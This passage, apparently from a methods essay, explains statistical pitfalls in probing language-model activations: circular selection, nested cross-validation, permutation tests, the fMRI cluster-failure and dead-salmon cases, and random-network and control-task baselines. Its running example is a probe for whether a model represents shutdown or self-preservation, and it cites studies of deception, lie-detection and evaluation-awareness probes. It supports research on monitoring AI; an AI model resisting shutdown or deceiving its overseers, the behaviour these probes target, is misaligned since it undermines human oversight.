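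Kriegeskorte and colleagues found such a bias in simulated noise when one condition had more repetitions, and again when the noise was correlated across successive measurements, as it is in fMRI. For probes, unequal variance is a more likely problem. If one group of prompts varies more in length and style than the other, var(A) and var(B) will differ even if the groups are the same size. A researcher who picks features that respond to any shutdown notice, and then compares two kinds of notice, needs to check for unequal variance before using the same prompts for both steps.

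### How common the error was, and what to do about it

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked how often researchers did this by examining all 134 fMRI papers that five prestigious journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 didn't describe their methods well enough to tell.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues said explicitly that they were not concluding that the main claims of these papers were wrong. They counted a paper even if its only circular analysis was a side issue, and they could not measure how large the distortions were. They suspected that the most common type, using the same data to select a region and to average its activity, was also one of the milder ones. The survey is still worrying because it shows that the practice was normal in good journals. They thought incentives might help explain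 it, since circularity "beautifies results" and so makes them easier to publish.

The first step in their policy is to decide whether selection is necessary. A researcher can often test every location, correct for the number of tests and report the whole map. If she needs to select, she may use all the data for both selection and measurement only if she can show that the selection doesn't affect the result when there is no real effect. Otherwise she should select on one part of the data and measure on another. If that is impossible, she can try to simulate the bias or, as a last resort, mark every affected number in her figures.

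They also advise running the complete analysis, including selection, on random data. This takes little effort and would have immediately exposed the circularity in the decoding example. However, an analysis that finds nothing in random data may still be circular in some other way.

In the 2010 question-and-answer paper, Kriegeskorte and colleagues agreed with researchers on the other side of the debate that no one should draw statistical conclusions from a circular analysis. They were equally firm that no one should discourage exploration, as long as researchers label it as exploration and confirm what they find.

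Nichols and Vul disagreed about publishing plots as well as circular estimates. Nichols wanted the plots for spotting outliers, while Vul thought they were no more helpful than a drawing of the hypothesis. Poldrack would always look at such plots but not publish them. The 2009 paper partly supports Vul, because selection can also hide outliers by favouring voxels in which the other data points happen to fall in line with them.

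The 2009 paper also argued that new scanner runs from the same people count as independent data. According to the joint answer, this holds only for claims about the people studied. Similarly, testing a probe on near-copies of its training prompts won't support a claim about shutdown scenarios in general.

### The order of steps for a probe

*Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* counts any use of a test case's label before the final scoring as a leak. Under this rule, researchers can keep the activations that vary most across all prompts, because this ignores the labels, but keeping those that differ most between all the shutdown and printer prompts is a leak, because it uses the test prompts' labels.

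The rule applies to more than the choice of layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes 2,000 deception probes. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The probes covered only three layers, so these shares may not hold elsewhere. Still, picking the best of ten instruction wordings by test score may bias the result more than picking the best layer that way.

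Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates accuracy. With 80 balanced test prompts and a meaningless score, the threshold with the highest test accuracy will give about 0.57 on average, where chance is 0.5.

The two procedures below have mostly the same steps in a different order. A fold is one of several equal parts of the data, each used once as the test set.

| Wrong order | Right order |
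|---|---|
| 1. Compare layers, token positions and features on all prompts, and keep the best. | 1. Divide the prompts into folds and set one aside as the test fold. |
| 2. Divide the prompts into folds. | 2. Using only the other folds, compare layers, token positions, features, penalties and thresholds, and keep the best combination. |
| 3. Fit a probe on all folds but one. | 3. Refit the probe with that combination on all the training folds. |
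| 4. Adjust the penalty and threshold to improve the score on the remaining fold. | 4. Score it once on the test fold. |
| 5. Repeat for each fold and report the average. | 5. Start again from step 2 with another test fold, and report the average once every fold has had its turn. |

Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes, illustrates the difference with 200 imaginary patients, 1,000 random gene measurements and a diagnosis decided by coin flips. Choosing the 20 most promising genes using all the patients, before dividing the patients into folds, gave an error rate of 3%. A rough calculation for a study of this size suggests a rate nearer 20%, but both figures are far too low, because no method can beat 50% on coin flips. Choosing the genes again within each set of training folds gave an error rate close to 50%.

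Comparing the settings in step 2 usually requires splitting the training data itself into folds. This two-level procedure is called nested cross-validation. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested it on random data. When they used ordinary cross-validation both to tune a classifier and to estimate its error, the estimate was too low. Nested cross-validation gave an almost unbiased estimate.

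### A worked example

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used this method to test whether a model's activations before it writes any code can predict if the code will work. The study used 444 programming tasks and recorded 2,560 activations per layer at the last token of each prompt. With so many fewer tasks than activations, a probe could have separated the training data whatever the labels.

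Di Cicco split the tasks at random into 80% training and 20% test data, and did this 50 times. Each time, Di Cicco used five-fold cross-validation within the training set to compare all 40 combinations of eight layers and five penalty strengths, then refitted the best combination on the full training set and scored it once on the test set. The scaling of the activations also used only training data.

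The average AUC was 0.881. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper reports a margin of ±0.008, but this only measures how much the average depends on the random splits. All 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks, and a standard approximation puts the uncertainty about new tasks at around ±0.035. The result is clearly above chance with either margin.

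The best layer varied between splits. It was layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and every other layer in at least two. The score of 0.881 therefore describes the whole procedure, including the search for a layer, rather than any particular probe. It is suitable for showing that the activations contain the information, but less suitable for showing that one specific direction represents self-preservation, since each split produces its own direction. For that, a researcher should choose one direction, freeze it and test it on new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) follows this pattern by choosing each probe's layer on one group of benchmarks, then applying it unchanged to others.

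### Does the order matter much in practice?

Nested and ordinary cross-validation sometimes give similar results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared them for probes of whether a model's answers are correct. Ordinary cross-validation scored 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for another. But it used a fixed setting, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone picked the best of many settings.

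The choice of layer matters far more when performance varies widely between layers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports results for an existing lie-detection probe at two layers of the same model. On one test set, its AUC was 0.51 at layer 5 and 0.96 at layer 36. On another, it fell from 0.29 to 0.00, so at layer 36 the probe ranked every pair of lie and truth in the wrong order. Someone who chose the layer after seeing these scores could make the probe look excellent or useless.

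Some recent papers still choose settings by their test scores, though they often disclose this. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports, for each model, the layer with the highest score on the held-out data, and acknowledges that a practical system could choose the layer using other data.

Nested cross-validation also can't control choices that people make outside it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chose settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third, which is the right order. But the researchers disclose that they picked the fixed setting for their main analysis after examining those results. A researcher who reads the test scores, rewrites a few shutdown prompts and runs everything again has made the same kind of choice and needs new test prompts, even if her code never mixes the folds.

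## Permutation tests and false positives in brain imaging

Nichols and Poline's 2009 defence of the brain–personality studies relied on corrected thresholds. It works only if researchers apply a correction and the correction holds the chance of any false-positive voxel to 5%. That same year, a scan of a dead fish drew attention to the need for correction, and Nichols later helped show that corrections often failed to hold the chance to 5%.

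Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, using a threshold of p < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests. Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. This is unsurprising, because about eight voxels should pass by chance on average, and smoothing the images makes chance results clump together. With a correction, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25. Omitting the correction was common at the time. In the full version of the paper, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volumes of the journal *NeuroImage*,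 and about a quarter reported no correction.

### Three million analyses of resting brains

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the corrections in SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages for fMRI. They used scans of 499 healthy people from Beijing, Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Oulu in Finland, who had done no task in the scanner. Eklund and colleagues made up task timetables, such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest, and analysed the scans as if people had followed them. Each analysis looked for either activation in one randomly drawn group or a difference between two such groups, and any such result would be a false positive.

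They ran 1,000 random analyses for each combination of settings, about 3 million in total, and counted how many produced at least one significant result. That share is the familywise error rate, which a proper correction should keep at 5%. With 1,000 analyses, the measured rate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4% if the true rate is 5%.

The results depended on whether the software used voxelwise or clusterwise inference. Voxelwise inference tests each voxel separately, which makes weak effects hard to find, so most researchers used clusterwise inference. They kept every voxel that passed a preliminary threshold, then tested whether any group of neighbouring voxels among these was larger than noise would produce.

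| Method | Familywise error rate (should be 5%) |
|---|---|
| Voxelwise, standard correction | Mostly below 5% |
| Clusterwise, preliminary threshold p < 0.001 | Mostly above 5%, but much better than with p < 0.01 |
| Clusterwise, preliminary threshold p < 0.01 | Often 50% or more, and up to 70% |
| Permutation test comparing two groups, voxelwise or clusterwise | About 5% |

A rate of 70% means that 70% of the analyses of data with no real effect found at least one false cluster. The share of published clusters that are false may be different, because it also depends on how often researchers study real effects.

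Many researchers instead used an informal rule, accepting any cluster of ten voxels that each passed p < 0.001. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015), found that this rule produced false positives in 50% to 90% of empty analyses with nearly all the software functions tested. The paper took ten voxels to be 80 cubic millimetres, which is close to the 81 cubic millimetres of the salmon's cluster.

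### Why the standard methods failed

To judge whether a cluster is surprisingly large, the software has to know how far chance fluctuations spread from one voxel to its neighbours. SPM and FSL calculated this with random field theory, a branch of mathematics that describes smooth noise, while AFNI simulated smooth noise. All three assumed that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In the curve that Eklund and colleagues plotted for comparison, the correlation between voxels d millimetres apart is

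exp(−d² / 50)

The software's assumed curve gives a correlation of 0.61 between points 5 millimetres apart, 0.14 at 10 and almost zero at 20. Real scans matched the curve at short distances, but their correlations fell much more slowly at longer ones. Noise therefore formed large clusters more often than the software predicted. The error was largest with the lenient preliminary threshold because it produces wide clusters, whose size depends on correlations over longer distances.

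The software also assumed that the noise was equally smooth throughout the brain, but smoothness varied. False clusters appeared most often in the smoother areas, especially the posterior cingulate cortex.

AFNI also had a programming error that made its p-values too small and went unnoticed for 15 years. Its developers fixed it in 2015. The error attracted a lot of attention, and *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) quotes a *Wired* headline: "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question". But the error can't have been the main cause of the false positives, because SPM and FSL didn't have it and still produced too many.

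A stricter final threshold removes fewer false positives than its nominal rate implies. Moving from a nominal rate of 5% to 1% should remove 80% of them. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) reports that it removed only about 31% with OLS, an FSL method that ignores the uncertainty in each person's result. The reduction was smaller because an incorrect null distribution is often most wrong in its tails.

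The choice of method also matters for real experiments. In the 2015 version, Eklund and colleagues reanalysed data from people performing tasks, and one cluster had a p-value of 0.018 with OLS and 0.249 with a permutation test.

### How a permutation test works

A permutation test builds its null distribution from the data. Suppose a brain region's response is 5, 6, 8 and 9 in four patients and 2, 3, 4 and 7 in four controls. The averages are 7 and 4, a difference of 3. If being a patient has nothing to do with the response, any four of the eight people were equally likely to be the ones labeled "patient". There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and in four of them, including the actual grouping, the difference is 3 or more. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 0.057.

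With 20 people in each group there are about 138 billion arrangements, so researchers use a random sample of them:

1. Run the analysis with the real labels and record the result.
2. Shuffle the labels in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true.
3. Repeat the entire analysis with the shuffled labels, including any step that selects voxels or settings, and record the result.
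4. Do this B times, and count how many shuffled results are at least as large as the real one.
5. Calculate the p-value:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If the null hypothesis is true, the real result is no more likely to be the largest than any of the B shuffled results, so its chance of being the largest is 1/(B + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no shuffle repeats another or the original arrangement.

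Many programs leave out the ones that should be added to the numerator and denominator of a permutation p-value. Phipson and Smyth (2010) point out in *Permutation p-values should never be zero* that this makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/B, where B is the number of shuffles, and that some come out as exactly zero. A zero is especially harmful when a researcher corrects for many tests. Suppose she tests 96 probes with 99 shuffles each, and one probe beats all its shuffles. The correct p-value is 0.01, which a Bonferroni correction multiplies by 96 to give 0.96. If the program reports zero, the corrected value is still zero.

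The permutation test did better on the resting scans because a shuffle moves whole brain images between groups. Every shuffled comparison therefore contains the real noise, with its long-range correlations and uneven smoothness, so the test works without a formula for that noise. In the two-group comparisons, neither the preliminary threshold nor the amount of smoothing affected the permutation test's error rate.

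### Keeping the best result from each shuffle

Permutation tests can also correct for searching many locations. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on another type of brain scan, explains that a search produces a false positive somewhere exactly when its largest null result passes the threshold. The researcher therefore only needs to know how large the largest result tends to be by chance. To estimate this, the researcher searches every location after each shuffle and keeps only the largest result, known as the maximum statistic.

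In this invented example, a researcher tests four locations and shuffles the labels nine times:

| Labels | Location A | Location B | Location C | Location D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Shuffle 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shuffle 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.6 | −0.9 | 2.2 |
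| Shuffle 5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle 6 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Shuffle 7 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Shuffle 8 | 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Shuffle 9 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 1.2 |

Location D's real value is 2.0, and no shuffle reaches 2.0 at that location. Without a correction, its p-value is (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1, the smallest that nine shuffles allow. But two of the nine values in the last column are above 2.0, so the corrected p-value is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. Location A's value of 2.6 is higher than every number in the last column, so its corrected p-value is still 0.1. A real study would use thousands of shuffles.

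Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for correlation between tests. For the 96 empty probes described earlier, the Bonferroni threshold was an accuracy of about 0.70. If every pair of probes had scores with a correlation of 0.9, the maximum statistic threshold would be only about 0.64.

A search can also be over versions of an analysis rather than locations. In *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea*, Hou, Pang and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish 21 patients from 21 healthy people using the connections between 90 brain regions. They ran their classifier ten times, with the most promising 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the connections, and reported the highest accuracy, 83%. For the null distribution, they repeated all ten versions after each of 10,000 shuffles and kept the best accuracy each time. Against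 this distribution, the 83% had a p-value of 0.0001. Some of the other versions reached 69%, which would have a p-value of about 0.01 if the 42 predictions were independent coin flips and nobody had searched, but had a p-value of 0.067 against the best of ten.

The 83% accuracy is still the best of ten, so it probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new patients. Hou and colleagues reshuffled the training labels separately for each of the 42 people they held out in turn. Using the same shuffle in all 42 rounds would have preserved the dependence between rounds and probably given a wider null distribution and larger p-values.

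### Which labels can change places

A shuffle of the data is a fair comparison only if it was as likely to occur as the real arrangement. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) calls this condition exchangeability and defines it formally: when the null hypothesis is true, rearranging the data does not change their joint probability distribution. The observations may depend on each other, as long as the dependence is the same between all of them.

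Repeated scans of the same people break this condition. Suppose a study scans five patients and five controls 20 times each, and there is no real difference between the groups. People differ from one another with a variance of 1, and each person's scans vary around that person's average with a variance of 1. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

√(2 × (1 + 1/20) / 5) ≈ 0.65

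If the researcher shuffles all 200 scans freely, each person's scans end up spread across both groups, and the differences between people largely cancel out. The shuffled results have a standard deviation of only about

√(2 × 2 / 100) = 0.2

An ordinary chance difference of 0.65 now looks more than three standard deviations from zero, and roughly half of such studies would report a significant difference. The researcher should keep each person's scans together and shuffle the ten people, which gives 252 possible arrangements.

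Successive scans of one person cause a related problem, because each resembles the one before. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data*, a review of methods for decoding brain activity, notes that such scans are not exchangeable and that group studies therefore assume exchangeability only between people.

Researchers often need to restrict the shuffling further. If the scanner's signal drifts between runs, scans from different runs will differ even when the task has no effect. Researchers can then validly swap task labels within a run but not between runs. Winkler and colleagues call each such run an exchangeability block.

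The same applies to any other property that the design holds constant. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in monkeys that sorted pictures by colour or shape, and trained classifiers to predict the category from the neurons' activity. When they had balanced the trials for reward, they shuffled the category labels separately within the rewarded and the unrewarded trials. This broke the link between activity and category but kept the link between activity and reward. They gave neurons from the same recording session the same shuffled labels, which preserved the correlations between those neurons.

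Restricting the shuffles in a small study can noticeably raise the smallest possible p-value. Twelve people in two groups of six can be labeled in 924 ways, but if they form six matched pairs and labels can be swapped only within a pair, there are only 64. The smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.016.

Continuous properties such as age don't divide people into neat blocks. Winkler and colleagues recommend first fitting a model that contains only age, then shuffling the variation that age doesn't explain and adding the age effect back. The resulting p-values are approximate, but the method performed well in simulations.

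As *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis* explains, a significant result from a valid permutation test shows that the groups differ but not how. A few people with extreme values could be responsible for the difference. The test also doesn't rule out confounds, so a probe that detects only the urgency of the shutdown notices will easily outperform its shuffled versions.

### Where permutation failed too

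A study of a single group has no second group to swap labels with, so researchers use sign flipping instead, as *Evaluation of Second-Level Inference in fMRI Analysis* describes. They reverse the sign of the results for a random subset of people, recompute the statistic for every voxel, and repeat. This treats responses of +2 and −2 as equally likely when the task has no effect, so it requires independent errors with a symmetric distribution.

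On the resting scans, sign flipping sometimes produced too many false positives, especially in the data from Oulu. In their 2018 paper, Eklund and colleagues tried to fix this by transforming the data to reduce asymmetry, limiting the influence of outliers, and correcting more thoroughly for head movement. At best, each fix helped with only some settings and datasets.

They then mapped the false clusters, and the Oulu map pointed to a large vein that runs along the top of the brain. The signal there happened to follow the invented timetables in many people. Comparing two groups cancels such an artefact because both groups have it, but sign flipping doesn't. It assumes that chance effects point in different directions in different people. The test had found an effect that was consistent across the group, but the effect came from blood vessels rather than a response to a task.

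Eklund and colleagues brought the false positive rate in the Beijing and Cambridge data to about 5% with two changes. They cleaned the scans with ICA FIX, which separates each scan into components and removes those that a classifier identifies as noise. They also switched to a two-sided test, which looks for both increases and decreases and is less sensitive to asymmetry. The Oulu scans had voxels about twice as large as Beijing's, which made them more vulnerable to noise from breathing and pulse, and the classifier had been trained on scans with smaller voxels. After Eklund and colleagues retrained it on hand-labelled components from ten people at each site, the rate in the Oulu data also reached 5%. They tested this repair at only one level of smoothing. The same cleaning did not fix FSL's OLS method, which still had the wrong null distribution.

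### The critics and the 40,000 studies

Some critics thought the invented tasks were to blame. Slotnick objected that real experiments usually compare two tasks, but these had only one. Flandin and Friston noted that everyone had the same timetable, so the "false" activations might reflect something people's brains really did at the same moments. Eklund and colleagues responded with two new designs that each compared two invented tasks with longer rests between them. One design also gave each person a different random timetable. The error rates stayed about the same, and if anything were slightly worse with the random timetables.

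In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) made the narrower point that the standard methods' results also depend heavily on the resolution to which researchers resample their images. The 2016 study used only the default of 2 millimetres, which limits how far its exact percentages apply to other studies. Resolution is also another setting that can affect the error rate.

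The paper's most widely repeated claim was an exaggeration. The summary implied that the results cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. Nichols wrote in a blog post, *Bibliometrics of Cluster Inference*, that this was the one number he regretted. A follow-up on the same blog, NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), reports that he and his co-authors asked the journal, *PNAS*, to replace the sentence with one about "a number of fMRI studies". The journal first refused, on the grounds that the change corrected an interpretation and not a fact, but later published the correction.

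Nichols also made a rough estimate of how many papers had used the worst setting, a preliminary threshold of 0.01 or looser. He multiplied the 40,000 by the share that contained original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that used clusters, and the share of those with the lenient threshold:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,580

In 2018 Eklund and colleagues revised the estimate to about 2,500 of 23,000 studies, or just over 10%. Nichols had earlier calculated that about 13,000 papers applied no correction for multiple comparisons, the same error that the dead salmon study demonstrated.

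None of this shows which findings are wrong. A large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might well survive a better analysis, while one that barely passed that threshold is very doubtful. Few researchers had shared their data, so nobody can check most of the findings by reanalysing them.

### Empty data that resemble real data

Before 2016, researchers had tested these methods mostly on simulated noise. Noise simulated with a bell-shaped correlation curve satisfies the assumption that real scans violate, so a faulty method can pass the test. The random-number check that Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend has the same limitation. It exposes circular steps in an analysis, but not differences in structure between real noise and the random numbers. The resting scans exposed those differences because they contained everything that normally affects a scan except the task.

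A drawback of using real data as null data is that nobody can be certain they contain no signal. The vein in the Oulu scans is an example. Eklund and colleagues acknowledge that one could argue for excluding those scans, but they kept them because they expected that many published studies used data of similar quality. I think this was the right decision, because a method that works only on unusually clean scans will mislead people who use it on ordinary ones.

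Resting scans can also understate a method's false positive rate. One FSL method, FLAME1, had very few false positives on them, partly because it allows for true differences between people in how strongly they respond to a task, and resting scans contain no such differences. When Eklund and colleagues instead compared groups that had equal, real responses to a task, FLAME1 had about the same error rate as the OLS method. A good null dataset therefore keeps everything about the real data except the effect being tested. For a claim about shutdown, this means using prompts that match the shutdown prompts in template, length and tone but contain no threat to the model. A network with random weights, the nearest counterpart to the dead salmon, removes far more than the threat.

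## Probes that succeed on randomly initialised networks

A probe can often read a text's properties from the activations of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) names such results after a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs in a scanner. The paper uses the term for any case in which a complete analysis returns an explanation for a system that lacks the relevant mechanism.

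Their simplest example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights randomised. They recorded its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated many components of the activations with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also beat guessing in cross-validation.

The two results have different causes. The correlations are like the salmon's voxels, and a correction for the number of tests should remove them. The probe's accuracy can stay high after such a correction and on new sentences, because a random network's activations contain information about the review. Crediting that information to the model's training would be a mistake, and held-out data can't reveal it, so researchers need another kind of comparison.

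### Control tasks

Researchers knew about the problem before BERT became popular. In 2018, several groups found that probes could recover grammatical information from randomised networks, and some began to use such networks as a baseline. Zhang and Bowman found that trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when the probe had few training examples, probably because memorising words takes more examples than learning a rule.

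Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a different baseline, which changes the labels and keeps the trained network. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a predecessor of BERT. Such a probe might simply memorise that "dog" is a noun. To measure this, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang then defined

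selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task, but this is poor evidence that it found more grammar, since it was also much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

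Hewitt and Liang gave each word a single random label that it kept wherever it appeared. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. The survey by Barez and colleagues omits this part of the design, describing the labels simply as random.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises the use of the control task as one. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike for the real task. This is a fair criticism of selectivity as an exact measure of what a model represents, but it matters less if the control task is used only to show that a probe can memorise.

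For shutdown prompts, a researcher can assign random labels to templates instead of words. Suppose she has 20 templates with 20 prompts each. She gives each template a random label and trains a probe on some prompts from every template. If this probe predicts the random labels of the remaining prompts as well as a probe trained on the real labels predicts the real ones, the second probe may only be recognising templates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from the reasoning will help the model to answer directly. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels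 within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by about 0.27 in AUC on average, so they detected more than position.

A difference-of-means direction has no fitted weights, so its capacity to memorise isn't the main concern. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, adapted the control task to such directions. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of prompt pair i, the control direction is

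d = (1/n) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. This keeps the same activations but removes the meaning of the labels. Noël applied it to published directions that supposedly detect whether a model recognises a test. The published score was the largest distance between any layer's AUC and 0.5. Across four models and two prompt formats, the meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of it. Three of the models beat the control by two standard deviations under one format, and none did so under both. Noël doesn't conclude that the directions are empty, but their scores are clearly much less impressive than they look beside an AUC of 0.5.

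### Three experiments with 100 random networks

To build a random-network null, a researcher keeps the real labels but gives a network of the same architecture new random weights, runs the same texts through it and trains the same kind of probe. After repeating this many times, she can compute a p-value with the same formula as for a permutation test. A permutation test checks for any information about the labels in the activations, whereas this test checks whether the trained model makes more of that information available than a random one does.

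Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| Property | Model | What they randomised | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Whole network | No layer differs significantly |
| Part of speech | BERT | Whole network | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160m | Everything except the word embeddings | The last layers are clearly better |

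For sentiment, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than chance, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers and a larger sample might have made it significant. Probes on newer models also do better. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.97 for a sentiment probe transferred between language models, 13 points higher than a classifier that used only the words.

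To study parts of speech, Méloux and colleagues used 500 sentences and one probe per layer. The effects were much smaller when they compared the trained model with random networks than when they compared it with a rule that always guesses the most common tag. The comparison with random networks measures what the trained model adds, so they warn against concluding that only the middle layers contain grammatical information. Much of that information is already available from the words and survives a pass through random layers.

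The experiment on places tested whether a probe could predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The probe's score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it could predict. The word embeddings, which are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer, gave an R² of about 0.45 on their own. These embeddings came from the trained model, so they could already reflect which places appear in similar texts. After the embeddings passed through random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. Trained layers scored slightly higher than random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations. This figure is so large because the random networks hardly differed from one another. A researcher should also report the gain in R², which shows how much the training added.

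The number of random networks limits how small the p-value can be. With 100 of them and a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.12, so the maximum-statistic method is a better choice. Using very few random networks also weakens a test, because it gives a poor estimate of how much such networks vary. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares trained and random networks on how well they predict brain responses to language. On one benchmark, networks trained on simple stories scored 0.057 higher than random ones, with a p-value of 0.018 before correction for twelve tests and 0.145 after. The estimate of the variation between networks had only about two degrees of freedom.

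### The words are in the input

A random network gives each token a random vector that is the same wherever the token appears, so "wonderful" always has one vector and "dull" always has another. Two random vectors of 768 numbers, the size used in BERT, have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, where 1 would mean they point the same way. The words are therefore easy to tell apart.

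Suppose a researcher averages these vectors over a text of n tokens. If the word w appears count(w) times and has the vector e(w), the average is

h = (1/n) × Σ count(w) × e(w)

A linear probe multiplies this by its weights p, which gives

p · h = (1/n) × Σ count(w) × [p · e(w)]

The term in brackets is a single number for each word, so the probe is a word-counting classifier. It can learn a positive number for "wonderful" and a negative one for "dull" even if the network has learned nothing about either word.

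Later layers don't erase this information, because each one adds to a running total that still contains the original vectors. Attention also carries information to the last token, since it is close to a plain average of the earlier tokens when its weights are small and random. A probe that reads only the last token can therefore detect which words came before.

In the office-assistant example, the shutdown notices contain words like "shut" and "operators", while the harmless notices mention a printer, so a probe on a randomly initialised network would probably separate them almost perfectly. A probe accuracy of 95% on the trained model would therefore be almost no evidence that the model had learned to represent shutdown, let alone its own survival.

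A classifier that counts words is a check that takes even less compute than a random network. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence about a model only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and the most common answer. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tests probes on descriptions of ten emotions, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. A probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%. A word-based classifier reached 54.6% and a probe on the model's initial embeddings reached 54.5%, so the later layers added only about 9 points. Comparing the layer 11 probe only with one trained on shuffled labels, which reached 10.6%, would suggest a gain of 53 points.

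Models sometimes add much more than this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On its 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the word-counting classifier. The baseline's performance also depends on how much training data it has. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-based classifier for toxic text had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a small dataset can make a model look better by comparison.

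The best prompts for testing a claim about shutdown leave little for word counts to detect. Consider these two sentences:

- The operators will shut down the assistant and keep the server.
- The operators will shut down the server and keep the assistant.

If two sentences contain the same words but differ in who is being shut down, averaging their initial embeddings gives the same result for both. Random layers may still carry some information about word order, which is a reason to run the random networks on these pairs as well. If the trained model does much better than the random networks, it has learned something about who is being shut down. What it has learned may only be grammar, but that is more specific than the topic.

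### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

The 16,000 candidate features in the earlier correlation example could come from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large collection of directions and approximates each activation h as a sum of a few of them:

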